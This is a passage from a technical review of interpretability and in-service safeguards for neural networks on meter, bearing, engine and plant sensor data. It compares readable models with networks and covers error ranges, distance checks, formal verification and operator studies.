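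Mishra also argues that Chronos relies mainly on detecting abrupt changes, because 1,024 features in the middle layer got the label for an upward shift. But fewer than ten got the label for a downward shift, which would be strange in a general detector of change. Mishra also does not give the label of the feature with the largest effect. Even so, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026), which applies the method to medical records, cites the study as revealing "causal feature hierarchies".

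### Whether forecasting networks need superposition

There is less reason to use an autoencoder if the network has nothing to disentangle. In *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, Yıldırım (2026) tested this on PatchTST, a much smaller forecasting transformer, using eight standard datasets, including electricity consumption and the same kind of substation data. Yıldırım cut the network to a single layer, and its errors on most of the datasets were close to those published for the three-layer version, though up to 16 percent higher on one.

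Yıldırım then trained autoencoders of different sizes on that layer and put their reconstructions back into the network. If the layer held many overlapping features, a larger autoencoder should separate more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Making the autoencoder eight times larger changed the forecast error by an average of only 0.214 percent. Multiplying the ten most active features by five moved the forecasts by an average of 0.031, on data scaled to a standard deviation of 1. The largest shift, 0.061, was in the electricity data.

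The smallest autoencoder preserved the forecasts almost perfectly on several datasets, so a larger one had little to improve. This fits Yıldırım's view that these datasets are simple enough for a network to forecast without superposition. It is weak evidence about Chronos, which has to handle many kinds of series, and Yıldırım did not examine the attention heads. The result does give someone with a small network trained for one task a reason to inspect the original units before training an autoencoder.

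### Readable features in untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied a version of the randomised-weights check to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on language models with up to about 7 billion weights, and on copies with random weights. A separate language model described what each feature responded to, and the researchers tested how well each description predicted its feature's activity.

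In many settings, especially with the larger models, the random copies scored about as well as the trained ones. The random copies' features were simpler, often responding to a single word or part of a word, and did not become more abstract in later layers. Some of the structure therefore comes from the text, and random weights preserve it. Heap and colleagues recommend comparing every such result with one from a randomised network.

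The same could easily happen with meter data. An autoencoder on an untrained network might well produce a neat "kettle comes on" feature, just as such a network's heatmap can mark the kettle. Mishra's labels for shifts and trends also need to be compared with results from an untrained network, and the paper does not include this comparison.

### Autoencoders built for sensor data

Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, published in October, adapt the autoencoder to records from several sensors. Some of its features are available to every sensor and others belong to one sensor only:

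x̂ = W_shared z_shared + W_c z_c + b

where c is the sensor that the activation came from. A separate gate decides whether a feature is active, so that the pressure to keep most features off does not also shrink the active ones. Training also discourages the active features from changing between neighbouring stretches of data that look alike.

Their test of a feature avoids the problem in the Chronos study, because it starts from the reconstruction:

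effect of feature i = average of (E_without i − E_rec).

They also subtract the feature's contribution directly from the original activation, to check that the effect does not depend on the reconstruction.

On three substation datasets, the new autoencoder preserved PatchTST's forecasts better than four others, with an error 4.3 to 26.4 percent below the next best. Part of this advantage may come from an extra training stage, absent from the other four, that rewards matching the forecasts. With a simple linear forecaster, an older design did better. The new autoencoder's features were also no more consistently related to measurable properties of the signal, such as slope or volatility.

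Liu and Xie looked closely at a few features that followed such a property and compared each with a control that was active about as often. Removing the shared features moved the forecast 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as removing their controls. For features belonging to one sensor, the ratio was 2.97 in one dataset but only 1.06 and 1.30 in the other two. The network seems to use some features that people can recognise, but between 205 and 251 features were active at once, on average, which is far too many for an operator to read as the reason for one forecast.

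### What a full account of an appliance detector would need

Work on household meters and bearings has mostly been limited to observing the networks' internal features. Zhang and colleagues altered the kettle's run in the input and watched the last feature maps. Besides changing the power, as described earlier, they varied the run's length and found that the maps fitted a kettle less well when it lasted more than eight minutes. Vieira and colleagues found features that responded to individual bearings. Neither group switched off or replaced an internal part, so neither established which features the answers depended on. The substation studies did include such interventions, but on networks that forecast rather than detect appliances or faults.

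A physics study is a better example to follow for a small detector. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examined a transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. It traced the classification to six of the network's sixteen attention heads and mapped how information passes between them, using a combination of ablation, patching and probes.

Ablating every feature map in one of CamAL's networks would take little computing. The network has roughly 960 maps, if the layers within each block are equally wide, so ablating each in turn on 1,000 windows would take under a million runs, or minutes to hours on a graphics card. The final maps' contributions to the output can be calculated without an experiment, because each is the map's average multiplied by its output weight. It is harder to work out what the earlier maps compute and how they combine.

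An engineer who claimed to have done this for a dishwasher detector would have to name the parts involved and say what each responds to, such as a burst of heating or the gap between two bursts. Two measurements would then test whether those parts, called a circuit, account for the answer:

faithfulness = p(dishwasher, with only the circuit working) / p(dishwasher, whole network)

completeness = p(dishwasher, with the circuit removed) / p(dishwasher, whole network)

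Faithfulness should be close to 1 and completeness close to 0. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used measures like these on a small language model. For 15 of 16 prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95, and the median size needed was 12. Removing 20 neurons typically cut the probability of the right word to 12 percent of its original value, while removing 11 random ones left it almost unchanged. For some prompts, though, a small circuit reproduced the answer but removing it did little harm, which suggests that other parts of the network could do the same job.

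The account should also hold in houses the engineer did not use to find the circuit, and it should explain mistakes as well as correct answers. If the circuit responds to two bursts of heating separated by a gap, the engineer should be able to predict that a washing machine with a similar programme will trigger it falsely, and confirm this on real recordings. The same procedure should fail on a network with random weights.

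With five networks for each appliance, the engineer would have to do this work five times for the dishwasher alone and check the results again after any retraining.

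## Choosing a readable model or training for explainability

Tracing even part of a small network takes a lot of work, so it is reasonable to ask whether a model that needs no tracing would do the job. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read directly. A separate explanation can never match an opaque model on every input, since one that did could replace the model. If an explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, nobody can tell which tenth of the answers it gets wrong. A readable model avoids this problem because its own working explains its answers.

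The argument works best against explanations that are simplified copies of the model. It applies less well to an occlusion score, which measures how the network's output changed when someone hid part of the input. Rudin objects that heatmaps leave out too much. In one example, the heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" on the same photograph looked almost the same. The husky heatmap marked the part of the picture that mattered but did not show why the answer was a dog.

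### Whether readability costs accuracy

Rudin calls it a "myth" that a readable model must be less accurate. Part of the evidence comes from a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. On a fixed dataset, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent. Reading the models then helped the team find errors in the data, and the most accurate models they eventually built used only a few meaningful measurements.

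Another example is a list of three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences. In one Florida county, it predicted re-arrest about as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk score with more than 130 factors. But experts designed COMPAS by hand, as Rudin points out, so we can learn little about neural networks from this comparison.

Rudin thinks designers can make even image networks partly readable without losing accuracy, but the claim is strongest for data whose entries are meaningful on their own, such as the age of a cable. A single reading in a vibration recording means nothing by itself, so engineers must turn the signal into meaningful measurements, called features, before they can build a model as simple as a list of rules. This step may lose information that a network could have used.

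### Features that follow from the physics

For bearings, physics says which measurements to take. Each ball rolls between a fixed outer ring and a turning inner one, so its centre moves at half the speed of the inner ring's surface. In the earlier example, with nine balls and 30 turns a second, this carries the balls around the bearing 12 times a second. Nine balls passing a pit in the outer ring 12 times a second make 108 knocks. The inner ring gains 18 turns a second on the balls, so a pit in that ring makes 9 × 18 = 162 knocks. In the earlier notation, the inner-ring frequency is

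(n/2) × f × (1 + d/D).

Apart from a little slipping, these frequencies depend only on the bearing's dimensions and speed.

An ordinary spectrum may hardly show these knocks, because each one makes the metal ring at perhaps several thousand hertz for a few milliseconds, and most of the energy is at that frequency. To obtain the envelope spectrum, the software keeps only the higher frequencies, traces the outline of the ringing, and calculates the spectrum of that outline. For the pit in the outer ring, this gives the peak at 108 Hz described earlier, and usually smaller peaks at its multiples.

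Vieira and colleagues measured the envelope spectrum at one to five times each fault frequency. They also measured five properties of the raw signal: its average strength, its total range, its lopsidedness, how much of it comes from rare spikes, and its crest factor, which is the highest peak divided by the average strength. A steady hum has a crest factor of about 1.4, while a quiet signal with sharp knocks can exceed 5.

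### A random forest against a neural network

The researchers trained a random forest on these features. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a random selection of the data. They compared it with a tuned version of the convolutional network from their leakage experiments. The table shows the average AUROC on unseen bearings.

| Data | Forest, engineered features | Network, raw vibration | Network, ordinary spectrum | Network, envelope spectrum |
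|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWRU | 85.06% | 63.22% | 70.90% | 74.51% |
| Paderborn | 69.76% | 55.08% | 63.93% | 79.56% |
| Ottawa | 85.58% | 90.69% | 93.12% | 89.86% |

The forest scored clearly higher on the CWRU data and lower on the other two datasets. On a fourth dataset, from Hanoi, it scored 80.50 percent against 76.86 percent. Vieira and colleagues conclude that the better choice depends on the dataset.

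They suspect that networks memorise individual bearings when the training data has little variety. That may be part of the reason, but the network won on the Paderborn data, where the training sets contained only seven faulty bearings, compared with 12 for CWRU. It won there only when given the envelope spectrum instead of raw vibration, which raised its score by 24 points, so knowledge of how bearings fail helped the network too.

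The Ottawa result may slightly overstate the network's performance, because the researchers used the Ottawa data both to pick its design from five candidates and to tune the artificial variation of its training recordings. They then applied both choices to the other datasets. On Paderborn, the two best models' scores varied by 13 to 16 points between splits, so a 10-point gap there is not very reliable.

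Although the forest won, it was not good enough to act on alone. On the CWRU data, at the threshold where it caught 90 percent of faults, it raised false alarms on 27 percent of recordings without an inner-ring fault. The false-alarm rate was 42 percent for outer-ring faults and 35 percent for ball faults.

A random forest is not readable either. A forest of 500 trees, each up to ten splits deep, could make 5,000 comparisons to reach one answer, and no short explanation would summarise them. An engineer can interpret only its inputs. If the forest reports an outer-ring fault, the engineer can look for the peak at 108 Hz, which is an advantage over a network that takes raw vibration as input. But these experiments test engineered features, so they don't show how much accuracy a readable model would lose.

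### A short tree and an additive model

Mollel, Stankovic and Stankovic (2022), in *Using Explainability Tools to Inform NILM Algorithm Performance*, trained a single decision tree to distinguish five appliances by three features: how far the power rises, how far it later falls, and the time in between. A simplified tree with thresholds close to theirs might read:

1. If the power rises by more than 2,700 watts, it is a kettle.
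2. Otherwise, if it later falls by less than 1,180 watts, it is a toaster.
3. Otherwise, if it falls by less than 1,800 watts, it is a microwave.
4. Otherwise, if the rise and fall are 570 to 780 seconds apart, it is a dishwasher.
5. Otherwise, it is a washing machine.

Anyone reading this tree can see that it will mistake a 1,200-watt toaster for a microwave, and Mollel and colleagues' tree did make this mistake. Its F1 score ranged from 0.61 for the washing machine to 1.00 for the kettle. The test used three months of data kept out of training, but from the same house, so it doesn't show how well the tree would work in another home.

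Their own tree had so many branches that they used plots to work out which features mattered. The plots suggested that the size of the rise mattered least overall, so they removed it. F1 rose from 0.71 to 0.84 for the dishwasher and from 0.61 to 0.72 for the washing machine, with small losses for the kettle and microwave. Rudin expects this kind of improvement from readable models, but both versions were scored on the same three months, so the gain may be partly luck.

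To keep a tree short, the training program can penalise its size. Rudin describes methods that minimise

share of examples misclassified + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it removes at least one percentage point of error. Finding the best short list of rules is computationally hard, and somebody who knows the equipment must supply good features. Rudin accepts these difficulties but considers them less serious than the harm from a flawed model in a high-stakes decision.

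An additive model gives each observation its own points and adds them up. A made-up one for kettles might be:

| Observation | Points |
|---|---|
| Power rises by 2,000 to 3,000 watts | 3 |
| It falls back after one to five minutes | 2 |
| It stays within 50 watts in between | 1 |
| A similar burst follows within an hour | −2 |

probability of a kettle = 1 / (1 + e^(4 − score))

A normal boil scores 6, which gives a probability of 88 percent. A dishwasher that heats steadily for ten minutes and then heats again scores 2, or 12 percent. If a family makes a second pot of tea within the hour, the first boil scores only 4, or 50 percent, and a reader can see why from the table.

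Additive models also avoid disagreement between attribution methods. For a given reference input, occlusion and Shapley values divide the score identically, because no observation's points depend on another's. This independence also limits what the model can express. A second burst takes two points off the score whether the first lasted two minutes or ten, while a decision tree could treat those cases differently.

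### An event-based system with a readable front end

Hart's approach of looking for steps in the total power is still in use. Gerasimov, Kamyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Explainable NILM*, combine it with modern classifiers and detailed recordings of voltage and current, taken 30,000 times a second. Their system works as follows:

1. It calculates the average power p in each cycle of the mains supply, of which there are 50 or 60 a second.
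2. It reports an event when |p − μ| / σ exceeds 30, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the previous ten cycles.
3. It subtracts the current in the cycle before the event from the current in each of the 18 cycles after it, and takes the median. This leaves the current of the appliance that switched.
4. It splits that current into waves at the mains frequency and its multiples, called harmonics, and keeps eight numbers: the size of the first wave and the cosines of seven waves' timings.
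5. Boosted trees, which are decision trees trained one after another to correct the remaining errors, identify the appliance from the eight numbers.
6. Shapley values estimate how much each of the eight contributed.

A person can follow the first three steps by hand and predict when they will fail. If the power normally varies by 2 watts, the detector registers any jump above 60 watts. If a television raises that variation to 20 watts, the threshold rises to 600 watts, and the detector can miss a fridge starting. The fourth step is tedious by hand but exactly defined, and each result has a physical meaning, at least to an electrical engineer, though few householders could use a result such as the cosine of the seventh harmonic.

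The boosted trees are the part of the system that people can't follow. The system builds them in 150 rounds, with up to eight questions per tree, and such software usually adds one tree per appliance type in each round. With 13 types, that would be 1,950 trees. The Shapley values describe this calculation from outside, with the limits discussed earlier, so calling the whole system transparent is an overstatement.

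Gerasimov and colleagues also tried simpler classifiers on the same eight features, which gives a direct estimate of how much accuracy is lost by choosing a more readable model. On PLAID, a public dataset of appliance recordings, the boosted trees classified 90 percent of events correctly, a single decision tree 84 percent, and logistic regression, a kind of additive model, 80 percent. A single tree large enough to reach 84 percent may also have been hard to read.

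The 90 percent figure covers only events the detector had already found. Training used recordings of single appliances and testing used several running together, but the researchers do not report keeping the same devices from appearing in both sets, so leakage may have inflated the scores. The system often confused soldering irons with light bulbs, which is understandable because both are purely resistive and can draw similar currents. It needs 19 cycles of data, about 0.4 seconds, for each event.

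### Training a network with its heatmaps in view

Another approach keeps the neural network but changes its training. In *XNILMBoost*, the Strathclyde researchers who had measured the quality of appliance heatmaps add a penalty for untidy ones:

training loss = prediction error + β × penalty(heatmap)

The heatmap here is each reading multiplied by its gradient, which is quick to calculate, and β sets how much tidiness counts. One penalty favours heatmaps that mark few readings. For n positive scores sorted from largest to smallest, it is

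Σₐ (2a − n − 1) mₐ / Σₐ mₐ.

Scores of (4, 0, 0, 0) give −3 and scores of (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, so a program that minimises the loss prefers the first. (The published formula omits the sorting, but only this order has the intended effect.) The other penalty favours smooth heatmaps:

Σᵢ |mᵢ₊₁ − mᵢ|

This is 8 for scores of (0, 4, 4, 0) and 12 for (4, 0, 4, 0).

The researchers tried many values of β and accepted a network if it did better than the ordinary one on a combined measure of faithfulness, stability under noise and concentration. Training took 32 to 50 percent longer.

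The tests covered three network designs and three appliances in each of three datasets, always in a house not used for training. F1 rose in 23 of the 27 comparisons, and the average change over all 27 was about 0.04. The largest gain was for a microwave in the American data, from 0.362 to 0.516. The worst result for error in watts was for a boiler in the Greek data, where the error rose from 4.42 to 7.48. With one test house per dataset and no repeated training runs reported, many of the smaller gains could be due to chance.

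The effect on explanations was mixed. For Integrated Gradients heatmaps, deleting the highlighted readings increased the error in watts by more than before in 23 of the 27 comparisons, which suggests the heatmaps became more faithful. Stability under noise improved in only 13 of the 27, although the smoothness penalty was meant to improve it. Some of these figures need checking because two different networks have identical results for the boiler.

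### Teaching a small network to copy a heatmap

A large network may not fit on a cheap device in the home, where processing the data would protect the household's privacy. Engineers can train a small "student" network to imitate the outputs of a large "teacher", a technique called distillation. Batic (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI Systems for Smart Grid Management*, found that a student could copy the teacher's answers while producing quite different heatmaps. The remedy was to reward similar ones:

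training loss = distillation loss − γ × cos(teacher's heatmap, student's heatmap)

The cosine compares the pattern of the two sets of scores and ignores their size. If the teacher's scores are (0, 3, 1), a student with (0, 6, 2) gets the maximum of 1 and a student with (3, 0, 1) gets 0.1. The weight γ ranged from 0.30 to 0.85, depending on the appliance.

The teacher first trained on four UK-DALE houses. The teacher and student then trained on 30 percent of the data from five REFIT houses, with one label per window, and Batic tested them on the rest. The teacher's average F1 was 0.63 and the student's was 0.67. A later version of the student reached 0.72 and took up 0.44 megabytes for all five appliances.

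It is unclear how much of this came from the heatmaps. Batic says that the heatmap term improved the results for every appliance, but the tables include no results for a student trained without it. The later version also made better use of windows in which the appliance never ran, which would reduce false detections even without the heatmaps. A student can also pick up its teacher's errors. The teacher detected only 42 percent of the moments when a kettle was on, and the first student's F1 for kettles was 0.47, below the teacher's 0.55.

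### Does a tidy heatmap mean an understandable network?

A network trained to produce tidy explanations may only look easier to understand. Adding 0.001 × sin(1,000x) to the output of a network with one input, x, changes the output by at most 0.001 but changes the gradient by as much as 1. Two networks can therefore give nearly the same answers and have very different gradient heatmaps, so training could tidy the heatmap while barely changing how the network reaches its answers.

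The penalties in *XNILMBoost* probably did more than change the heatmaps' appearance, because predictions in unseen houses usually improved. They may have made the networks rely less on accidental details of the training houses. Faithfulness also improved, though neither penalty rewards it directly. The sine wave would barely affect Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradients along the whole route, where the wave contributes at most 0.002.

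The reply is weaker than it looks, because faithfulness was part of the measure used to accept a network. The deletion test also measures how much the error grows, so a network that starts out more accurate has more accuracy to lose. The largest gains in faithfulness tended to occur where the original network had scored poorly. The reply would be more convincing if the test also deleted the same number of random readings for comparison and included a network trained with an ordinary penalty on large weights. A distilled student was trained to match its teacher's heatmap, so that match is not evidence that the student works properly.

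A network that really does depend on fewer readings is easier to compare with the meter record, but people still cannot follow how it combines them.

### Conditions that favour each choice

When recordings come from only a few machines, it is sensible to start with engineered features and an older type of model, because the model does not have to learn from scratch what a fault looks like. The Paderborn result shows that this approach does not always perform better. Rudin suggests requiring companies that sell opaque models to report how accurate readable ones are on the same task. A buyer can ask for this comparison, with both models tested on the same unseen units. A neural network is more likely to be worth using if the training data cover many varied machines.

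Engineered features are a better choice when the physics of a fault is known, provided that somebody records the machine's details. If a mechanic fits a bearing with eight balls instead of nine and otherwise similar dimensions, the outer-ring fault frequency drops from 108 to 96 Hz, and a model that still checks 108 Hz may miss the fault. A network trained on raw vibration doesn't need the dimensions, though it too may have learned to respond to 108 Hz. The case for a network is stronger for detecting attacks on a water plant, because there is usually no such formula for them.

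The sampling rate limits which features the data can contain. Detecting harmonics requires thousands of readings a second, while readings every few seconds are enough to show steps in power. In half-hourly data, a three-minute boil at 2,000 watts adds only 200 watts to one average, so the step is no longer visible. A network could still infer the boil from the household's habits, but that would work poorly in other houses, where habits differ.

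How much accuracy to give up for a readable model depends on the consequences of an error. For an informational bill, six fewer mistakes per hundred may matter more than a readable tree. If a charge depends on the answer, the tree has an advantage because the customer can dispute a particular step. For an automatic shutdown, engineers can check a short set of rules for cases it would miss before the plant relies on it. A readable model still has to meet the same limit on missed faults as a network, because it is not safer if it misses more real faults.

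## Running the network in service

A company that chooses a neural network over a readable model can limit the harm from the network's mistakes without tracing how it reaches its answers. Engineers first run the network alongside the existing method. They then set limits based on physics, reject unfamiliar inputs and attach an error range to each answer. Once people act on the answers, engineers log the outcomes and test the network again after any change.

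### A trial run without acting on the answers

During the trial, the network reads live data while the factory maintains its machines as before. Software stores every answer with the time and the network's version, but nobody acts on the answers. The mechanics shouldn't see them, because a mechanic who knows the network reported a fault will look harder for one.

Engineers then compare the stored answers with what the mechanics found. They should inspect some bearings that both the network and the existing method passed as sound, since both may have missed the same fault.

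A trial reveals false alarms sooner than missed faults. In a plant with 12 bearing faults a year, the earlier formula for emergencies shows that a network that caught all 12 could still have a true miss rate of 22 percent. A year's trial is therefore long enough to reject a bad network but far too short to justify cancelling inspections. Several plants with similar machines could pool their results.

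### Limits from physics

Some answers cannot be right, and a few lines of ordinary software can catch them. In a house without solar panels, an appliance cannot use more power than the main meter records. A bearing's remaining life should not jump by 200 hours overnight unless somebody replaced the bearing. For a water tank with vertical sides,

change in level = (inflow − outflow) × time / area.

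If 20 cubic metres of water an hour flow into a tank with an area of 12 square metres and 14 flow out, the level should rise by half a metre an hour. If the sensor shows a rise of only 0.1 metres after an hour, there may be a leak, a faulty sensor or an attack, and the software can raise an alarm even if the network reports normal operation.

These limits don't catch answers that are possible but wrong. For example, the network that attributed an average of 31.5 watts to appliances that were off would pass in any house drawing more than that. If a network gives an impossible answer, such as 3,000 watts when the meter reads 2,500, the software should record a failure rather than lower the answer to 2,500, because a network that is wrong by that much may also make errors that nobody can detect.

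### Refusing unfamiliar inputs

A neural network produces an answer for any input of the right size, even one unlike anything in its training data. A separate program can measure how far each new input is from that data and refuse to pass on the answer if the distance is too great. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, d. For two sensors whose readings have been rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1,

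d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

where x and y are the readings and ρ is their correlation. Suppose the flow and pressure at a pump have a correlation of 0.9. When both are 1.5 above average, the distance is about 1.5. When the flow is 1.5 above and the pressure 1.5 below, it is 6.7. Each reading is ordinary by itself, but the pump almost never produces the two together. For long windows, engineers usually apply the measure to a short list of features instead of the raw readings.

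Somebody must choose the cutoff for refusing unfamiliar inputs. If it refuses 1 percent of normal windows and the plant checks a new window every ten seconds, there will be about 86 needless refusals a day. Each refused window should go to the existing method or to a person. New faults are unfamiliar too, so silently dropping refused windows would lose some of the failures the network is meant to find.

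A study of milling machines suggests that distance checks also miss an important kind of change. In *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to grade the wear on a cutting tool from its vibration. Its average F1 over three grades of wear was 98.38 percent when the training and test data came from the same three tools. The average fell to 55.91 percent when they trained it on two tools and tested it on the third.

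One of the three tools vibrated much more strongly than the others late in its life, at 0.222 on one axis against about 0.13, and a distance check might well have detected that. The other two vibrated almost equally at that stage, yet the network scored only 47 and 65 percent on them. This may be partly because the tools wore at different rates, with one reaching 0.08 millimetres of wear after 16 cuts and another after 69. If the same vibration can accompany different amounts of wear, no check on the inputs will reveal the mistake.

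Chen and colleagues use a different safeguard, which flags an answer for human review if the network gives it a probability below 85 percent or a random forest gives a different one. Out of 920 answers, the safeguard flagged 9 of the 10 errors and 31 correct answers. The remaining error was a tool with normal wear that the network graded as severely worn with high probability. On older milling records from NASA, a version that used only a random forest's probability flagged 45 of 146 answers, including 24 of the 25 errors.

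These are good results, but all 920 answers were about tools the network had trained on. The researchers report no figures for the flag on unseen tools, where it would matter most. Two models that learned from the same tools could easily agree on a wrong answer.

### Attaching an error range

An estimate of 40 remaining cycles is of little use to an airline that doesn't know whether the error is typically 3 cycles or 30. Conformal prediction adds a range to any model's estimates by looking at its past errors. Suppose an engineer has 19 engines that played no part in training and whose true remaining life is known. The engineer picks one moment at random in each engine's record and notes how far the network's estimate was from the truth. In order of size, the errors in cycles are:

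1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 13, 15, 17, 19, 22, 26, 31, 44

For a 90 percent range with n engines, the margin is the error at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Here that is the 18th error, or 31 cycles. If the network estimates 40 cycles for a new engine, the range is 9 to 71 cycles.

If the new engine is comparable to the other 19, its error is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so the chance that it falls in the first 18 is 18/20, or 90 percent. This holds however the network works and whatever shape the errors have. The airline would plan around the lower limit of 9, since an overestimate is the dangerous mistake. An engineer could also calculate only a lower limit, using how far each estimate exceeded the truth.

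The 90 percent is an average over all engines. If three quarters of the engines are far from failure and the range is right for 98 percent of those, it can be right for only 66 percent of the engines close to failure and the average will still be 90 percent. The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of 19 engines, and about one set in twelve would give a margin that covers fewer than 80 percent of new engines. Taking 500 windows from the same 19 engines would not solve this, because windows from one engine tend to have similar errors.

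### Why the guarantee weakens when conditions drift

Suppose the airline's engines develop a new fault that adds 15 cycles to every error. The old margin of 31 cycles would then cover 13 of the 19 engines, or 68 percent. The range on the screen would be as wide as before, so nobody would see that it had become unreliable.

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) measured this loss for 12 ways of calculating 95 percent ranges on seven engineering datasets. One dataset covered turbofan engines with a fault absent from the training data, and another covered an air-quality sensor that went from autumn into winter. In the other five, the test cases lay beyond the training range. For example, a power plant was tested on days hotter than any in its training data.

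When the researchers split the data at random, the conformal methods covered at least 94.6 percent of the true values in every dataset. Under the severe changes, the 11 methods that always give a range covered 40 to 75 percent on average, and the researchers found no reliable difference in how the methods ranked. Tuning a method on the original data did not predict how well it would do after a severe change. Some ranges reached full coverage only by becoming twice as wide as the whole spread of true values, which made them useless for planning.

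The twelfth method was a weighted form of conformal prediction. It gives more weight to past errors from cases that resemble the current ones, and withholds a range if too few past cases do. Under severe change it withheld a range in 85 percent of cases overall and 98 percent in the five datasets that went beyond the training range. If the overall figure gives each dataset equal weight, the method withheld a range in only about half the cases involving the new engine fault and the winter sensor. That would fit the researchers' warning that it cannot detect a change in the relation between the inputs and the true answer, a limitation the distance check shares.

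Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the past cases by engine or site and reporting how often the range contains the true value, both for each group and overall. An airline should also treat a declined estimate as a normal event and plan an inspection for it.

### Logging outcomes

Once true values arrive, engineers can count how often the predicted ranges contained them. *SteelAgent* (2026), which describes a system that predicts the properties of steel, reports that the system's 90 percent ranges contained as few as 37.6 percent of the true strengths when all the data from one source was kept out of training. The average width of the ranges varied much less between tests than their coverage did, so width was a poor indicator of low coverage.

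If a network's 90 percent ranges are working, about 4 of the next 40 true values should fall outside them. Ten or more would fall outside by chance in only about 1 of every 200 sets of 40, so a count that high should trigger an investigation. The cause can't be identified from the count alone, and might be a new fault, a loose sensor or a change in how people use the machine.

Predictive maintenance makes outcomes hard to collect. If an airline removes an engine because the network estimates 20 remaining cycles, nobody finds out whether it would have run for 5 or 60. Mechanics can measure the wear on removed parts, and a factory can let some unimportant machines run until they fail. Mechanics also need to open a random sample of bearings that the network classified as healthy, or the log will contain false alarms and hardly any misses. An energy supplier can fit temporary submeters in a few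 homes each year for the same reason.

### Testing again after a change

Retraining the network, fitting a new sensor, changing a sensor's mounting or running the machine faster can make old test results irrelevant. After each change, engineers should replay a fixed set of recordings that includes past faults and past mistakes, and compare each new answer with the old one, because an average can hide a loss. For example, a new version may catch 95 of 100 faults where the old one caught 92, but miss four that the old one found, all on the same kind of pump.

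The engineers then repeat the test on unseen machines, recalculate the error margins and the cutoff for unfamiliar inputs, and run the new version alongside the old one for a while. They should keep the old version ready to restore.

### Proving limits on the outputs

Tests cover only the inputs tried, whereas formal verification proves that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a defined set. The kettle detector from earlier, which outputs max(0, b − a − 1,500), is simple enough to verify by hand. If a is between 150 and 250 watts and b is between 2,150 and 2,250, the jump, b − a, is between 1,900 and 2,100 watts. The output is then between 400 and 600, so the detector reports a kettle for every pair of readings in those ranges.

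Software can carry such ranges through a network layer by layer, but they tend to grow too wide. Suppose a network subtracts a reading from itself, which always gives zero. If the reading lies between 100 and 200 and the software treats the two copies separately, it computes a range of −100 to 100. Splitting the inputs into 100 to 150 and 150 to 200 narrows this to −50 to 50. The leading tools track some of the relations between values and split the inputs where that isn't enough. They produce a proof, an input that breaks the limit, or no answer in the time allowed.

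Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, applied this to a convolutional network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical parts. They checked stability, which roughly means that a small change in the readings causes only a small change in the estimate:

|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ε for every x′ within δ of x.

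They also checked monotonicity, which relates the estimate to a steady trend in a measure of the part's condition. For example, the estimate should not rise as signs of damage increase. Proving such properties for every possible input was too hard, so they proved them around individual points in the test data. They did not settle how well these local proofs substitute for a general one.

In 2022 the aerospace company Collins Aerospace supplied three such networks for an annual contest between verification tools, which still uses them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the latest results. The networks have between 60,000 and 262,000 weights and take 400 to 800 input values. The contest included 62 questions about them, of three kinds:

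- whether the estimate stays stable when 2 to 16 of the inputs change by 5 to 40 percent;
- whether it moves in the right direction when readings shift by 5 to 20 percent;
- whether it stays in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in given ranges.

Seven tools settled all 62 properties, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to the other 17. The designers varied the size of the input changes to make some questions harder, so a counterexample does not necessarily mean that a network is unsafe. The stability questions also involve changes to only 16 inputs at once, while real sensor noise affects all 400.

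CamAL's networks, at about 570,000 weights each, are larger than these, but size is no longer the main obstacle. The best tool in the contest proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million weights, including some that involved changing a single pixel, but it settled only 63 percent of the questions about six much smaller image networks chosen to be difficult. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a 2023 summary of its work with Collins Aerospace on a bearing-life network for ground maintenance, says the tools need further development to handle larger problems.

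A proof's value depends on the tool that produced it and the property it proves. Eight of the 13 tools in the contest gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked the required counterexample, so a buyer should ask for proofs of the same property from two tools. Ladner and colleagues note that results very close to a limit can depend on numerical details of the software that runs the network, which is a reason to retest the network after updating that software.

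The larger problem is that a network can satisfy every stability property and still be useless. For example, a network that always estimates 50 cycles is stable, and its estimate never rises as damage increases. Verification can rule out some erratic behaviour in a network that has already done well on unseen machines, but it can't replace testing on such machines.

### Whether explanations improve operators' decisions

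Adding a heatmap to an alarm may improve an operator's decisions, or may only make the operator more confident. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues tested this in an electronics factory in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024). Workers judged 9,600 times whether a product in a photograph was defective. All of them had help from a network, and some also saw a heatmap of the areas behind its answer. Those with heatmaps performed 7.7 percentage points better (95 percent confidence interval 3.3 to 12.0). In a second experiment, radiologists judged chest X-rays 5,650 times, and heatmaps improved their performance by 4.7 points.

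The result may not carry over to sensor records. A heatmap on a photograph can direct a worker to a visible scratch, but on a vibration record it highlights a stretch of signal that looks much like the rest, so a mechanic can't easily use it to catch a mistake.

Other experiments found that explanations can lead people to accept wrong answers. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether or not it was right, and did not improve their overall accuracy.

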